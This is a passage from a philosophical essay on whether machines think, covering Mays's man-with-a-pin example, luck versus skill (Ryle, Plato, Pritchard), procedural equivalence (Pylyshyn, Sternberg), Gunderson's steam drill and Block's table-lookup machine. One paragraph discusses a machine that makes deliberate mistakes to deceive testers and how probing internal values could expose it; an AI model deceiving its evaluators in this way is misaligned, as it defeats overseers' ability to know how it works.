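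A clerk might receive a sheet of figures each morning, multiply column A by three, add column B, subtract column C and report the row with the highest total. Nobody has told him that the rows represent horses, or that column A records what their sires won. He is as reliable as the formula, and his answer changes as it should when the figures change. He is also conscious of every step. Like the human computer Turing described, he follows rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". He is certainly thinking about sums, but not about horses. He doesn't treat a good pedigree as support for anything, because he doesn't know the figures describe pedigrees.

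Finally, an expert watches the horses walk round the paddock and says "the grey", but can't explain how she knows. Over the years she is right far more often than she would be by chance, and she changes her mind when a horse begins to sweat or shorten its stride. We readily call this judgment. *The Concept of Mind*, a 1949 book by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, contains a similar case, a wit who can make good jokes and detect bad ones but can't give anyone a recipe for them. So a person can have judgment without being able to state her reasons. It is harder to say whether the expert has reasons she can't state or merely responds to the right features.

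| Case | Reliable? | Sensitive to evidence about the horses? | Reasons concerning the horses? | Conscious judgment about the horses? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pin | No | No | No | No |
| Pin with race-fixers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copier | Yes | Only through the tipster | No | Only that the tip will win |
| Clerk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expert | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but unstated | Yes, of the verdict |

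The table supports Mays less than he might have hoped, because none of its cases removes consciousness and leaves everything else in place. We could try to construct such a case by letting the expert mark her card while her mind is on lunch. The example of the man with the pin doesn't help us judge whether she is thinking, and people would probably disagree about it, as they do about a bookkeeper who adds up a column absent-mindedly.

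The example also causes some trouble for the epistemic definition. A superstitious man may trust his pin so completely that he considers the statement that number 7 will win and consciously judges it to be true. He then meets the definition that Mays's remarks suggest. Mays could reply that the man had already picked the horse with the pin, so the judgment came too late to produce the answer. That seems right, but it means that a conscious judgment is not enough and must also help produce the answer.

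### Five winners running

One obvious response to the pin is to ask the man to do it again. Suppose that every race has twenty runners, that a pin is equally likely to hit any of them, and that an expert picks the winner one time in four. Suppose also that success in one race makes no difference to the next. Then the chances of picking five winners in a row are:

- with a pin, 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 3,200,000;
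- for the expert, 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 1,024.

Five winners in a row would be remarkable even for the expert, but she is 3,125 times as likely to pick them as the man with the pin. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. Each winner multiplies it by five, because her chance of picking one is 1/4 and his is 1/20, and 5⁵ is 3,125. A single winner favours the expert by only 5 to 1, which is weak evidence, but more than Mays's example suggests.

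The odds that the man is an expert depend on both the ratio and how likely he was to be one before he picked any winners. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against, one winner brings them down to 200 to 1 against. Five winners bring them to a little over 3 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 76%.

Starting odds matter especially when we hear about someone only because he won. If 3,200,000 people use pins, we should expect one of them, on average, to pick five winners in a row. If there are also 1,000 experts, we should expect about one of them to do it too. Someone interviewed in a newspaper for picking five winners is then about as likely to be a pin-user as an expert. An expert is still 3,125 times as likely as a pin-user to pick five winners, but there were 3,200 times as many pin-users to begin with.

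Turing used this kind of reasoning in an objection to his own test. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and he imagined an interrogator who asks for the suit of a hidden playing card 400 times. A man with telepathic powers gets 130 right and a machine that can only guess gets perhaps 104, so the interrogator can tell which is which. Guessing would average 100 right answers, and would reach 130 in fewer than one series in a thousand. Even without knowing how the man does it, the interrogator can be fairly confident that it isn't luck.

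### Why a record cannot expose a copier

A man who places the same bets as the expert has the same record. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 to 1 after every race, so we could not learn from even fifty years of results which of them can judge a horse.

Many people who seem to know about racing may be copying in a less obvious way. Someone who always backs the favourite, the horse with the shortest odds, will do much better than the man with the pin. But the odds depend on the bets of other people, some of whom have looked at the horses, so he is copying the crowd.

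To find out whether someone is copying, we can change the conditions. An examiner who suspects copying puts the candidates in different rooms rather than waiting for more identical marks. Turing suggested nearly the same thing for his telepath. He compared the case to an interrogator who talks to himself while a competitor listens "with his ear to the wall", and proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". We can likewise send the copier to a small meeting that the tipster doesn't cover. If he stops succeeding there, that suggests he relied on the tipster, which his record alone couldn't show. The clerk would be harder to catch, because he would go on doing well as long as someone sent him the figures.

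### Ryle's soldier

Three years before Mays's article, Gilbert Ryle (1949) asked in *The Concept of Mind* how we tell whether a soldier who hits the bull's eye was lucky or is a good shot. If he is a good shot, he can get on or near the bull's eye again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, his next few will probably get closer. He checks his breathing before he fires and can tell the man beside him what allowance to make for the wind. No single sign is enough to tell, but "a modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances" usually is.

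Ryle agrees with Mays that a single performance shows very little. A drunkard at a chessboard may make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck because most of his other moves break the rules, he wouldn't make the same move again in the same position, and he can't describe the threat to his own king. Nobody calls a parrot logical for squawking "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which it follows. Mays cites Ryle's book for a remark about how few machines occur in nature, but not for this passage.

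Mays would say that the drunkard lacks an inner act of judgment. Ryle thinks that the spectators are asking what the drunkard could and would do in other positions, not whether some hidden process took place. He adds that a sleepwalker or a man in a panic could have carried out any performance, "overt or inner", by accident. This is awkward for Mays. Suppose that sentences about breeding happen to run through the head of the man with the pin, and that they happen to favour the horse he hits. His correct choice now has an inner event to accompany it, but he is still only lucky. To tell whether those sentences were part of a judgment, we would have to know whether he would have chosen differently if they had favoured another horse.

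Repetition alone doesn't satisfy Ryle either. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but Ryle says in *The Concept of Mind* that we call neither intelligent. To be intelligent is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them", which involves detecting and correcting one's own lapses and improving on what went well. Ryle contrasts drill, which makes each performance a copy of the one before, with training, which lets each performance change the next. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footing and learns as he goes. The clerk with his columns has been drilled, and will apply the formula the same way even in a year when it has stopped working, while the expert will notice that something is wrong.

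Someone can use chance and still apply criteria. Turing recommended giving a learning machine a random element, and gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A person could try numbers at random until reaching 81, which works because 8 and 1 make 9, and 9 squared is 81. This person relies on luck to pick the numbers but checks each one. The man with the pin makes one stab and cannot check it before the race.

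Later work on practical skill has kept part of Ryle's answer. *Thinking What One Is Doing* (Turman, 2021) describes a group of theories on which knowing how to do something requires the ability to meet a standard reliably across a relevant range of conditions, which separates the ability from a fluke. These theories also add further requirements. Oakeshott's views on practical knowledge were close to Ryle's, as an essay in VoegelinView notes. Oakeshott would presumably have agreed that the test of a racing man is how he handles cases the rules don't cover.

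Mays could object that Ryle has described how we detect skill without saying what skill is. Ryle compares a skill to the brittleness of glass. A brittle glass would shatter if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. But a physicist can also explain what in the glass makes it shatter, and we might hope for a similar explanation of why the soldier would hit a moving target. Ryle says that his inquiry is "not into causes", and he can tell luck from skill without them, but finding out whether two equally good marksmen are doing the same thing requires knowing the causes.

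### The oral examination

Turing also had an answer to the problem of parroting. He wrote that his game, without the human competitor, is already used as an oral examination, or *viva voce*, to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner questions a machine about a sonnet it has written.

The witness explains that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, so the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would. The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner asks whether Mr Pickwick, the cheerful hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds the witness of Christmas, and then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

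Each question depends on the previous answer, so the witness can't have relied on a single prepared speech. The replies also draw on the metre of the line, what people find flattering, a character in Dickens, and the difference between a typical case and an exception. Luck might explain one good reply, but it is a hopeless explanation for several, just as it is for a long run of winners picked with a pin. It is even less plausible here because the witness has no printed list of twenty possible answers to choose from.

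An examiner could question the bettors in the same way, asking why they chose their horse and whether they would still back it if the ground were wet or the race were half a mile shorter. The man with the pin can't give a reason that has anything to do with the horse. The copier may be able to repeat what the tipster wrote, but will struggle once the examiner changes the distance. The clerk can cite his formula and might be able to apply it to different figures, but he can't explain why a high number in column A is a good sign.

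Mays dismissed the examination in one sentence, saying he did not think the machine's good showing was "relevant to the discussion". But good answers are relevant to whether the machine understands its sonnet or merely printed it. Examiners who fail a student for parroting are usually judging whether she understands the material, not what she feels.

The examination may fail the wrong person. The expert who says "the grey" and can't explain herself would do badly, perhaps worse than a fluent copier who had read the racing press for years. Ryle's wider range of performances is fairer to her. He describes a boy who has learned chess by watching others and can't state a single rule. The boy shows that he knows the game by making permitted moves, avoiding forbidden ones and protesting when his opponent cheats. Ryle judges him by what he does "on the board" rather than by what he can say. One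 could likewise test the expert by showing her new horses, or the same horse on a day when it is unwell. Turing's game allows only typed words, so it favours people who are good at putting things into words.

### Knowledge and lucky true belief

Philosophers have long worried about correct answers of this kind, though mostly in connection with knowledge. In Plato's *Meno* (translated by Lamb, 1924), Socrates imagines a man who knows the way to Larisa, and another who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. The second man will guide travellers just as well, so Meno wonders why anyone should value knowledge more highly than true opinion.

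Socrates answers with a joke about the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works could move. The statues are worth little unless someone ties them up, because they run away. True opinions are useful while they stay, but they soon leave the mind unless we fasten them with "causal reasoning", by which he means working out why they are true. They then become knowledge. Suppose both guides meet a stranger who insists that the road goes the other way. The man who has walked it will ignore him, but the other guide may well give up his correct opinion.

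The guide with the true opinion is still in a better position than the man with the pin. In Plato, Socrates says that things that happen by chance do not come from human guidance. The soothsayers he mentions are closer to the man with the pin, because they say many true things when inspired but have "no knowledge of anything they say".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, the traditional definition is that someone knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition excludes the superstitious man with his pin. Almost everyone agrees that it should, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several philosophers who hold that a lucky guess is not knowledge.

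But a justified belief can still be true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells Bertrand Russell's example of a woman who looks at a clock that reads noon and concludes that it is noon. She is right, and she has every reason to trust the clock, but it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a justified true belief and still doesn't know the time.

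Several philosophers have therefore added a condition to exclude luck. Duncan Pritchard proposes that a true belief is lucky if it would have been false in most similar situations in which the person formed it in the same way. By this test the man with the pin was lucky, because he would probably have chosen a loser if his hand had moved slightly. The woman who looked at the stopped clock was lucky too, since she would have been wrong if she had looked five minutes later. But the man whose pick was guaranteed by race-fixers would have been right wherever the pin landed, so his success isn't lucky in this sense, even though he exercised no judgment about the horses. Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through one's own competence and succeeding by luck handles this case better, because the competence belongs to the gang.

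Someone can also think carefully and still lack knowledge because he was right by luck. A careful student of Griffith and Oakeshott might weigh up breeding and form and back a horse that wins only because the three leaders collide while it is running fourth. He believes for decent reasons that it will win, but he doesn't know it, because he is right only by accident. He has certainly thought about it, though. Mays connects thinking with "knowing", but the example of the pin supports his point about knowledge better than his point about thinking.

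*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. It classes such successes as lucky and advises against relying on a system whose successes are "systematically lucky". But a wrong explanation is poor evidence of luck. The people in Maier's experiment who tied the two cords together gave wrong accounts of how the idea had come to them, yet they hadn't succeeded by luck. Whether a success is lucky depends on the process that produced the action, and the explanation may come from a different process. If the successes really are systematic, they also differ from those of the pin, which would fail in nineteen races out of twenty.

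### Which definitions the pin refutes

Mays's example of the man with the pin refutes any definition on which a correct answer is enough for thinking, if anyone has ever proposed one.

The man with the pin does not refute a definition that requires reliably correct answers, because he is hardly ever right. Refuting that definition takes the copier, Ryle's clock, or the version of the pin example with the race-fixers. He also does not refute Berkeley's definition, by which a machine thinks if it performs reasonable operations with information, because a pin performs no such operations.

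The pin is not much like the bank of relays Mays compared it with. His logical machine gives the right conclusion whenever it is working properly, and if someone changes the premises, the conclusion changes with them. It therefore has two of the four things the pin lacks. It is more like the clerk, who applies a formula accurately to figures that mean nothing to him. The clerk would have been a better example, and Mays would then have had to explain what understanding adds when the answers are already reliable and sensitive to the evidence.

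A test based on long and varied questioning also withstands these examples. Turing's examiner would expose the man with the pin almost at once, the copier soon afterwards, and the clerk once the questions went beyond the columns. Passing the test would still not prove that a system thinks. But to show that something could pass without thinking, a critic would have to describe a system much more elaborate than a pin, one that keeps answering new questions well although nothing in it resembles judgment.

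## Same answers by different procedures

The man with the pin gets correct answers by luck, but luck cannot explain the correct answers of Mays's logic machine, which is reliable. Mays objected that the machine reaches the conclusion in a different way from a person. He was right that two systems can give the same answers by different means, but it is much less clear that this shows one of them is not thinking.

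### Three ways to multiply 13 by 17

At the 1949 seminar with Turing, Jefferson mentioned that a man's brain-wave trace stops when somebody sets him a problem such as multiplying 13 by 17. The trace gives no clue to how he does the sum, and he could do it in at least three ways:

- By long multiplication, he works out that 7 × 13 is 91 and 10 × 13 is 130, and adds them to get 221.
- By the difference of two squares, he notices that 13 and 17 are each 2 away from 15, so their product is 15² − 2², which is 225 − 4, or 221.
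- By recall, he remembers having learned that the answer is 221.

An input-output function pairs questions with answers. Multiplication pairs 13 and 17 with 221, 13 and 18 with 234, and so on for every pair of numbers. A procedure is a sequence of steps that produces the answers. Long multiplication works for any two whole numbers, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, following such school methods takes no special ingenuity. The method of squares also works for any pair, but it is awkward for 13 and 18 because their midpoint is 15.5. Recall works only for products the man has already learned.

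If he gets all his sums right, a list of his answers will not show which method he used.

### How the logic machine reaches its conclusion

Mays made this distinction himself. He accepted that slide rules and abacuses perform computations by methods of their own, and he warned against confusing the "end-result" with the method. His example was the logic machine, which works by striking out combinations of true and false. With the premises "if A then B" and "A", it has four combinations to check:

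| A | B | Consistent with "if A then B"? | Consistent with "A"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | Yes | Yes |
| True | False | No | Yes |
| False | True | Yes | No |
| False | False | Yes | No |

Only the top row is consistent with both premises, and B is true in that row, so the machine displays B. Mays saw no insight in this process and called it "simply one of classification and sorting".

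Logicians call this method the truth-table test. It is mechanical, but it covers only propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can decide every question in the richer logic that also handles "all" and "some".

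A machine could also reach B without listing any combinations, by following a rule about the shapes of the symbols. When one line has "if", a letter, "then" and another letter, and a separate line has the first letter alone, the machine writes down the second letter. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* gives a similar example. We can conclude "P" from "P or Q" and "not Q", whether the letters stand for claims about John's marriage or for nothing at all.

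The Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Mays, who thought that steps which ignore the meanings of the symbols could not be thinking. Pylyshyn was impressed that such steps give correct conclusions about meaningful things, and he took this to support the idea that thought is itself a kind of computing. Neither conclusion follows from the example alone. It shows that a system can draw correct conclusions without attending to meaning, but not whether people do it that way or whether such a system is thinking.

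### How much the answers reveal

Suppose you have a sealed box with a button and a lamp. You press the button a thousand times, and each press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. The simplest explanation is that the machine has two internal states, on and off. But a machine with a counter could have behaved the same way for a thousand presses and then left the lamp off for good.

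In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that this problem is general. For any machine with a finite number of states and any finite set of tests, there is another machine that would give the same results in those tests but a different result in some further test. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that observations can set a lower limit on how many states a machine has but never an upper one. After a thousand presses you know that the box has at least two states, but it could have any larger number.

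Knowing the number of states in advance makes a machine much easier to identify from its behaviour. If a machine has 10 states and no two of them are equivalent, a test of 9 inputs is enough to tell any given pair apart. If the number is unknown, no algorithm can identify every such machine, though a great many can be identified, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*.

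Turing had already described a practical version of the difficulty in his 1950 article. He reported putting a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Testing every sixteen-figure number at two seconds each would take more than 500 million years. Turing was answering people who argued that human behaviour follows no fixed laws because nobody can find them, and his program was a counterexample because it followed fixed laws that nobody could find from its outputs.

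Moore and Turing were both concerned with predicting a machine's further answers, so their results are about how hard it is to discover an input-output function. Discovering the procedure is harder still. Even if you could ask a man every multiplication question, and so knew his function completely, you could not tell from his answers whether he used long multiplication or squares.

Answers can sometimes rule out a procedure. A man who relies on recall will fail at sums he hasn't learned. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* notes that psychologists rejected a simple neural network called the perceptron as a model of human learning because people can learn concepts that it cannot, such as "either red or square, but not both". However, most general theories of how the mind computes can produce the same functions, so psychologists can't choose between them on that basis.

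### Response times that fit two theories

One way to distinguish procedures that give the same answers is to measure something else, such as how long they take. In the 1960s the American psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list of symbols and then say, as fast as they could, whether a test symbol was on it. Their average response time rose in a straight line as the list got longer. Each extra symbol added about 35 to 40 milliseconds, which implied that people were checking between 25 and 30 symbols a second. Sternberg concluded that they compare the test symbol with the items in memory one at a time, which psychologists call serial processing.

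He also inferred from his data that people search to the end of the list even after finding a match, according to the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*. If they had stopped at the match, they would have checked on average only about half the list when the symbol was on it, and the line for "yes" answers would have been half as steep as the line for "no".

But parallel processing, or checking all the items at once, can produce the same straight line. Suppose that checking one item takes 40 milliseconds. A serial searcher needs 160 milliseconds for a list of four. A parallel searcher who has to divide their attention equally among the four items checks each one at a quarter of the speed, so all four checks finish after 160 milliseconds. The two searchers take the same time for a list of any length.

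Townsend explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990) that Sternberg had ruled out only parallel searchers who do not have to divide their attention. Their times would also rise with the length of the list, because the slowest of four checks usually takes longer than the slowest of two, but each added item would add less time than the one before. Around 1970 several psychologists, including Townsend, showed that parallel models with divided attention could match the straight line Sternberg had found. More realistic versions, in which the times vary from trial to trial, could match it too. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart" in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*.

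Townsend points out that a parallel machine made of wires or neurons works differently from a serial one even when the same equations describe their response times. To tell the two apart, psychologists need a better experiment, and he describes several. In one, every item on display is a target, and the person only has to find one. A serial searcher finds a target at the first item checked, so adding more targets makes no difference. Many parallel searchers get faster with more targets, because the search can end as soon as any one check finishes. People generally do get faster, which supports parallel processing in that task.

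Another experiment measures accuracy. People see five items together for 200 milliseconds, or see the same items one after another for 200 milliseconds each. A serial processor would have only about 40 milliseconds per item when the items appear together, so it should be less accurate then. The results of two early studies favoured parallel processing.

Whether people work serially or in parallel also seems to depend on the task. In experiments on matching patterns, people apparently worked in parallel on simple patterns and serially on complex ones. A more recent study of vision, *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups*, compared response times with the predictions of five models, and only one, a serial model, matched. So even when one set of data fits two procedures, other data may distinguish them.

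### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn introduced the terms "weak equivalence" and "strong equivalence." Two systems are weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Someone who works out 13 × 17 as 15² − 2² is weakly equivalent to someone who uses long multiplication, but not strongly equivalent.

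Turing's test can show weak equivalence at most. In 1972 researchers asked psychiatrists to compare the conversation of paranoid patients with that of PARRY, a program that simulated paranoia, and the psychiatrists could not reliably tell them apart. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* gives Weizenbaum's scripted program ELIZA as an example of passing the same test for the wrong reasons. But calling ELIZA weakly equivalent to a person is generous, since it would fail if asked to multiply 13 by 17.

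Strong equivalence depends on how finely we describe the procedure. A digital computer also does long multiplication, but in binary. To multiply 13 by 17, it treats 17 as 16 + 1 and adds 208 to 13, where a schoolchild adds 130 to 91. Both use the same procedure if we describe it as multiplying by one digit at a time, shifting the results and adding them up, but their individual steps differ. Two schoolchildren may also differ, if one knows by heart that 7 × 13 is 91 and the other has to add 70 and 21. If procedures must match in every detail to count as the same, probably no two people ever use the same one.

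### Finding out which procedure a system uses

Pylyshyn thought that the side effects of a procedure could reveal what the procedure was. He gave the example of a calculator that takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but no longer to add large numbers than small ones. The difference comes from the method it uses for each operation. The calculator is also especially quick at finding the logarithm of 1, perhaps because it has that answer stored.

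Timing would distinguish our three multipliers too. The man who uses squares should be very quick at 19 × 21, which is 400 − 1, and slow at 13 × 18. The one who uses long multiplication should find them about equally hard. Timing would also distinguish Mays's machine from a person. Every extra letter in the premises doubles the number of combinations, so with twenty letters there are 1,048,576. A person who knows that A is true, that if A then B, that if B then C, and so on as far as T, can get to T in nineteen steps. If we add a premise about a new, irrelevant letter, a person can ignore it, but the machine has twice as many combinations to go through.

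Wrong answers can be better evidence than right ones of which procedure someone used. In working out 13 × 17, a person who uses long multiplication but forgets to shift a row might add 91 and 13 and get 104. Someone who calculates 15² − 2² might forget to square the 2 and get 223, and someone relying on memory might give 234, which is the answer to 13 × 18. In a well-known memory experiment, people who had seen letters on a screen tended to confuse letters that sound alike rather than letters that look alike, which suggested that they had stored the sounds.

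Intermediate steps are more direct evidence of the procedure. A pupil working out 13 × 17 who writes 91 and 130 is probably doing long multiplication, and one who writes 225 is probably not. When the steps are in someone's head, we have to rely on what they tell us. People can be sincerely wrong about how they reached an answer, as they were in Maier's experiment with the cords.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is more sceptical, arguing that neither timing nor verbal reports can decide between rival models of human thought unless each kind of state in a model corresponds to a kind of brain state. Psychologists would therefore have to study procedures and the brain together. This argument has some merit, because we can predict a response time from a program only if we know how long each basic step takes, and we can't learn that from the program alone. Even so, we would need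 some very odd assumptions about the basic steps to explain why a man who did long multiplication was always quickest at problems like 19 × 21.

A system built to deceive is a more serious problem. The delays and errors Pylyshyn uses are good evidence of the procedure only if they are side effects of it, and the machine in Turing's game makes mistakes deliberately.

The best way around this is to interfere with parts of the process. Suppose the pupil has written down 91, and while he looks away we change it to 81. If his answer is now 211, he was using that number. If it is still 221, either he wasn't using it or he noticed the change. At the 1949 seminar, Young said that physiologists can stimulate points in the brain to see what happens, and asked whether people who worked on machines did the same. Somebody replied that they could apply impulses to a machine too. Researchers now do this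 with language models, where they can alter almost any internal value.

Mays was right that identical results do not show identical processes, but he was too willing to stop there. With enough access and good enough experiments, we can often find out whether a machine does something the way we do.

### From "different" to "not thinking"

Suppose that we have done so, and that the machine uses a different procedure. Mays's argument would then go like this:

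1. A person and a machine both conclude B from "if A then B" and "A".
2. The machine does it by sorting combinations, and the person does not.
3. So they reach the conclusion by different processes.
4. So the machine is not thinking.

A difference in process alone does not show that a machine isn't thinking. Someone who multiplies using squares follows a different process from someone who does long multiplication, and nobody concludes that one of them isn't thinking. Mays needs a further premise, most directly that only the human process counts as thinking.

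That premise is hard to defend, because there is no single human process. People multiply in different ways, and may reason in different ways too. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird has argued since the 1980s that people often draw conclusions by imagining the possibilities that the premises allow. If he is right, even Mays's second premise is doubtful, since human reasoning is sometimes rather like what the machine does. If any process counted as long as some person used it, a machine could begin to think just because someone somewhere had learned its method, which would be strange.

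A clearer counterexample is a student in her first week of a logic course. She is not yet used to the symbols, so she writes out all four rows of the table, crosses out three and reads off B. She follows the same procedure as Mays's machine, yet she is thinking by Mays's own definition, because she understands each row and knows why she crosses out those three. The procedure therefore cannot be what disqualifies the machine.

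Mays would presumably answer that the student has insight into what she is doing and the machine does not. That is a good answer, but it makes the comparison of procedures irrelevant. By his definition, an unconscious machine that copied every step of human reasoning would not be thinking, while a conscious man from Mars would be, even if he reasoned by steps no human had ever used. When Mays wrote that what matters is how a machine does something, he could have meant the steps it takes or the awareness that goes with them, but his argument works only if he meant awareness.

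Under a process definition, if a person's processing is of the right kind, then a strongly equivalent machine thinks too, because its processing is the same. But other processing might also be of the right kind. Turing granted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a man.

### The steam drill and the aeroplane

In *The Imitation Game* (1964), the American philosopher Keith Gunderson argued against the idea that matching results is enough to show thought. He described a parody of Turing's game in which an interrogator puts his foot through a hole in a wall and guesses whether a man or a woman on the other side stepped on it. A box that drops a rock on the interrogator's foot then replaces the man, and the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. Gunderson thought it would be absurd to conclude that rocks can imitate people.

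Gunderson's parody is unfair in one respect, because treading on toes requires far less ability than holding a conversation on any subject. His closing example, the American ballad of John Henry, is better. John Henry raced a steam drill with his hammer when men were digging railway tunnels by hand, and the drill eventually took over the work. As Gunderson observed, this proved that digging a tunnel doesn't take muscles, not that the drill had them. In the same way, a machine that holds a good conversation might prove only that doing so doesn't take thinking.

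Gunderson's steam drill has no muscles, but it does dig. "Muscle" refers to a kind of tissue, which we can look for inside the drill and not find, whereas "digging" refers to an activity that people, badgers and steam drills do in different ways. The example therefore helps Gunderson only if "thinking" is more like "muscle" than like "digging", and he cannot use the drill to show that it is.

People who take the opposite view usually point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. English speakers do not normally say that a submarine swims, though, while Russian speakers use the same verb for swimmers and ships. The two groups do not disagree about how ships move, so there is nothing to discover about whether ships *really* swim. Some philosophers would say the same about machines and thinking, and Turing's prediction that educated people would change how they used the word "think"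 suggests that he had some sympathy with this.

Other words distinguish between ways of reaching the same result, because people have a reason to care about the difference. Someone who goes up a mountain by helicopter reaches the same summit as someone who climbs it, but a climbing club will not give her a badge. The club cares how its members get to the top, though it doesn't insist on a particular route. A shopkeeper who wants to know what 13 boxes at £17 will cost needs only the right total, but a teacher who asks for 13 × 17 wants to know whether the pupil could do similar sums. She will not be satisfied if he has merely memorised the answer. She should accept either long multiplication or a difference of squares (15² − 2²), because he could use either method on other sums like it.

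Whether "thinking" names a result or a way of reaching it therefore depends partly on why we want to know. If we want to know whether a machine will be right about new cases, its procedure matters, but it need not resemble ours. If, like Jefferson, we want to know whether the machine has experiences, similar steps will settle the question only if those steps are what make someone conscious. Mays's man with the pin suggests that we don't use "thinking" for a result alone, but we may still use it for more than one way of reaching that result.

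An aeroplane shares part of a bird's procedure as well as its result. Mays says that the aeroplane's designers took the principle of the wing from the bird. He meant that machines work best when they perform a single function, and worst when they imitate a whole animal, like Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck, which ate food and appeared to digest it. But his example also suggests why we say that an aeroplane flies. Birds and aeroplanes both stay up because their wings push air downwards. A hot-air balloon stays up because it is lighter than the air around it, and we are more inclined to say that it floats.

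A machine might likewise think by steps quite unlike ours if it shared the relevant principle with us. Engineers can say what that principle is for wings, but philosophers have not agreed on what it is for thinking. Until we have some idea of it, we can't tell whether a machine that sorts combinations is more like the aeroplane or the balloon.

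## The machine that looks up every answer

Mays's logic machine is a hard case because people can reasonably disagree about whether sorting combinations is a way of thinking. A clearer case would be a machine that answers as well as a person does, but by a procedure so crude that hardly anyone would call it thinking. Shannon and McCarthy described such a machine in 1956 when they objected to Turing's supposed definition. Their machine looks up each response in a "dictionary" that takes account of everything said earlier in the conversation, which they thought would not match "our usual intuitive concept of thinking". Copeland quotes the passage in his introduction to Turing's article.

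Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, turned this remark into a full argument.

### Repairing the definition before attacking it

Block began by improving the definition he wanted to refute, so that nobody could blame its failure on careless wording. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than other people.

Under the crudest operational definition, a machine is intelligent if it passes Turing's test. This makes the test infallible, so Block replaced passing with a disposition to pass. Under his definition, a machine could pass by a fluke without being intelligent, or fail by accident despite being intelligent.

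A human judge may also reject a real thinker because its style is machine-like, or accept a program as simple as ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and required only that the replies be "sensible". He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without assuming what intelligence is, but for the sake of argument he let the behaviourist use the word. The replies must be sensible whatever the interrogator might have typed, so a machine cannot pass just because nobody asked it a hard question.

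Finally, someone can be intelligent without being disposed to show it, because he is paralysed or pretending to be stupid. Block therefore revised the definition to make intelligence the capacity, rather than the disposition, to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

This version avoids a well-known objection to behaviourism. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and we can just as easily imagine actors who show pain perfectly but feel none. Someone who perfectly pretends to be intelligent is much harder to imagine, because pretending that well seems to take intelligence. Block set out to describe such a pretender.

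### How the machine uses its table

If the test lasts an hour, people can type only a finite number of different conversations. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list them all and keep those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say.

The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for the whole hour, only matching strings and copying them.

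In a smaller version, the programmers write only one reply to each remark the interrogator might make at each point, and arrange the replies as a branching tree. If the interrogator had only 10 possible remarks at each turn, the programmers would need 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second and 10 billion for the tenth.

The table would also have to include pauses. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He therefore has the machine store a time for each character it types. With the right times, an interrogator who used timing to infer the machine's procedure, as Pylyshyn recommended, would wrongly conclude that it was doing long division.

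### The argument step by step

Block's argument runs as follows:

1. On the repaired definition, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types is intelligent.
2. The table machine can do this for an hour, and with a bigger table it could do it for any longer period.
3. The table machine is not intelligent.
4. So the repaired definition is false.
5. A person with the same capacity is intelligent, and what separates the two is how they produce their replies.
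6. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Most of the argument's force comes from the third step. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer, say Jones, thought of that pun and put it in the table. Jones's colleagues might call him clever, but they would have no reason to praise the machine.

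A critic may say that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about what goes on inside. Mays had made a similar complaint about Turing. Block answers with a story about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black in one game and white in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops admiring his chess without changing what they mean by "intelligent", because people already accept that a performance can mislead them about the performer.

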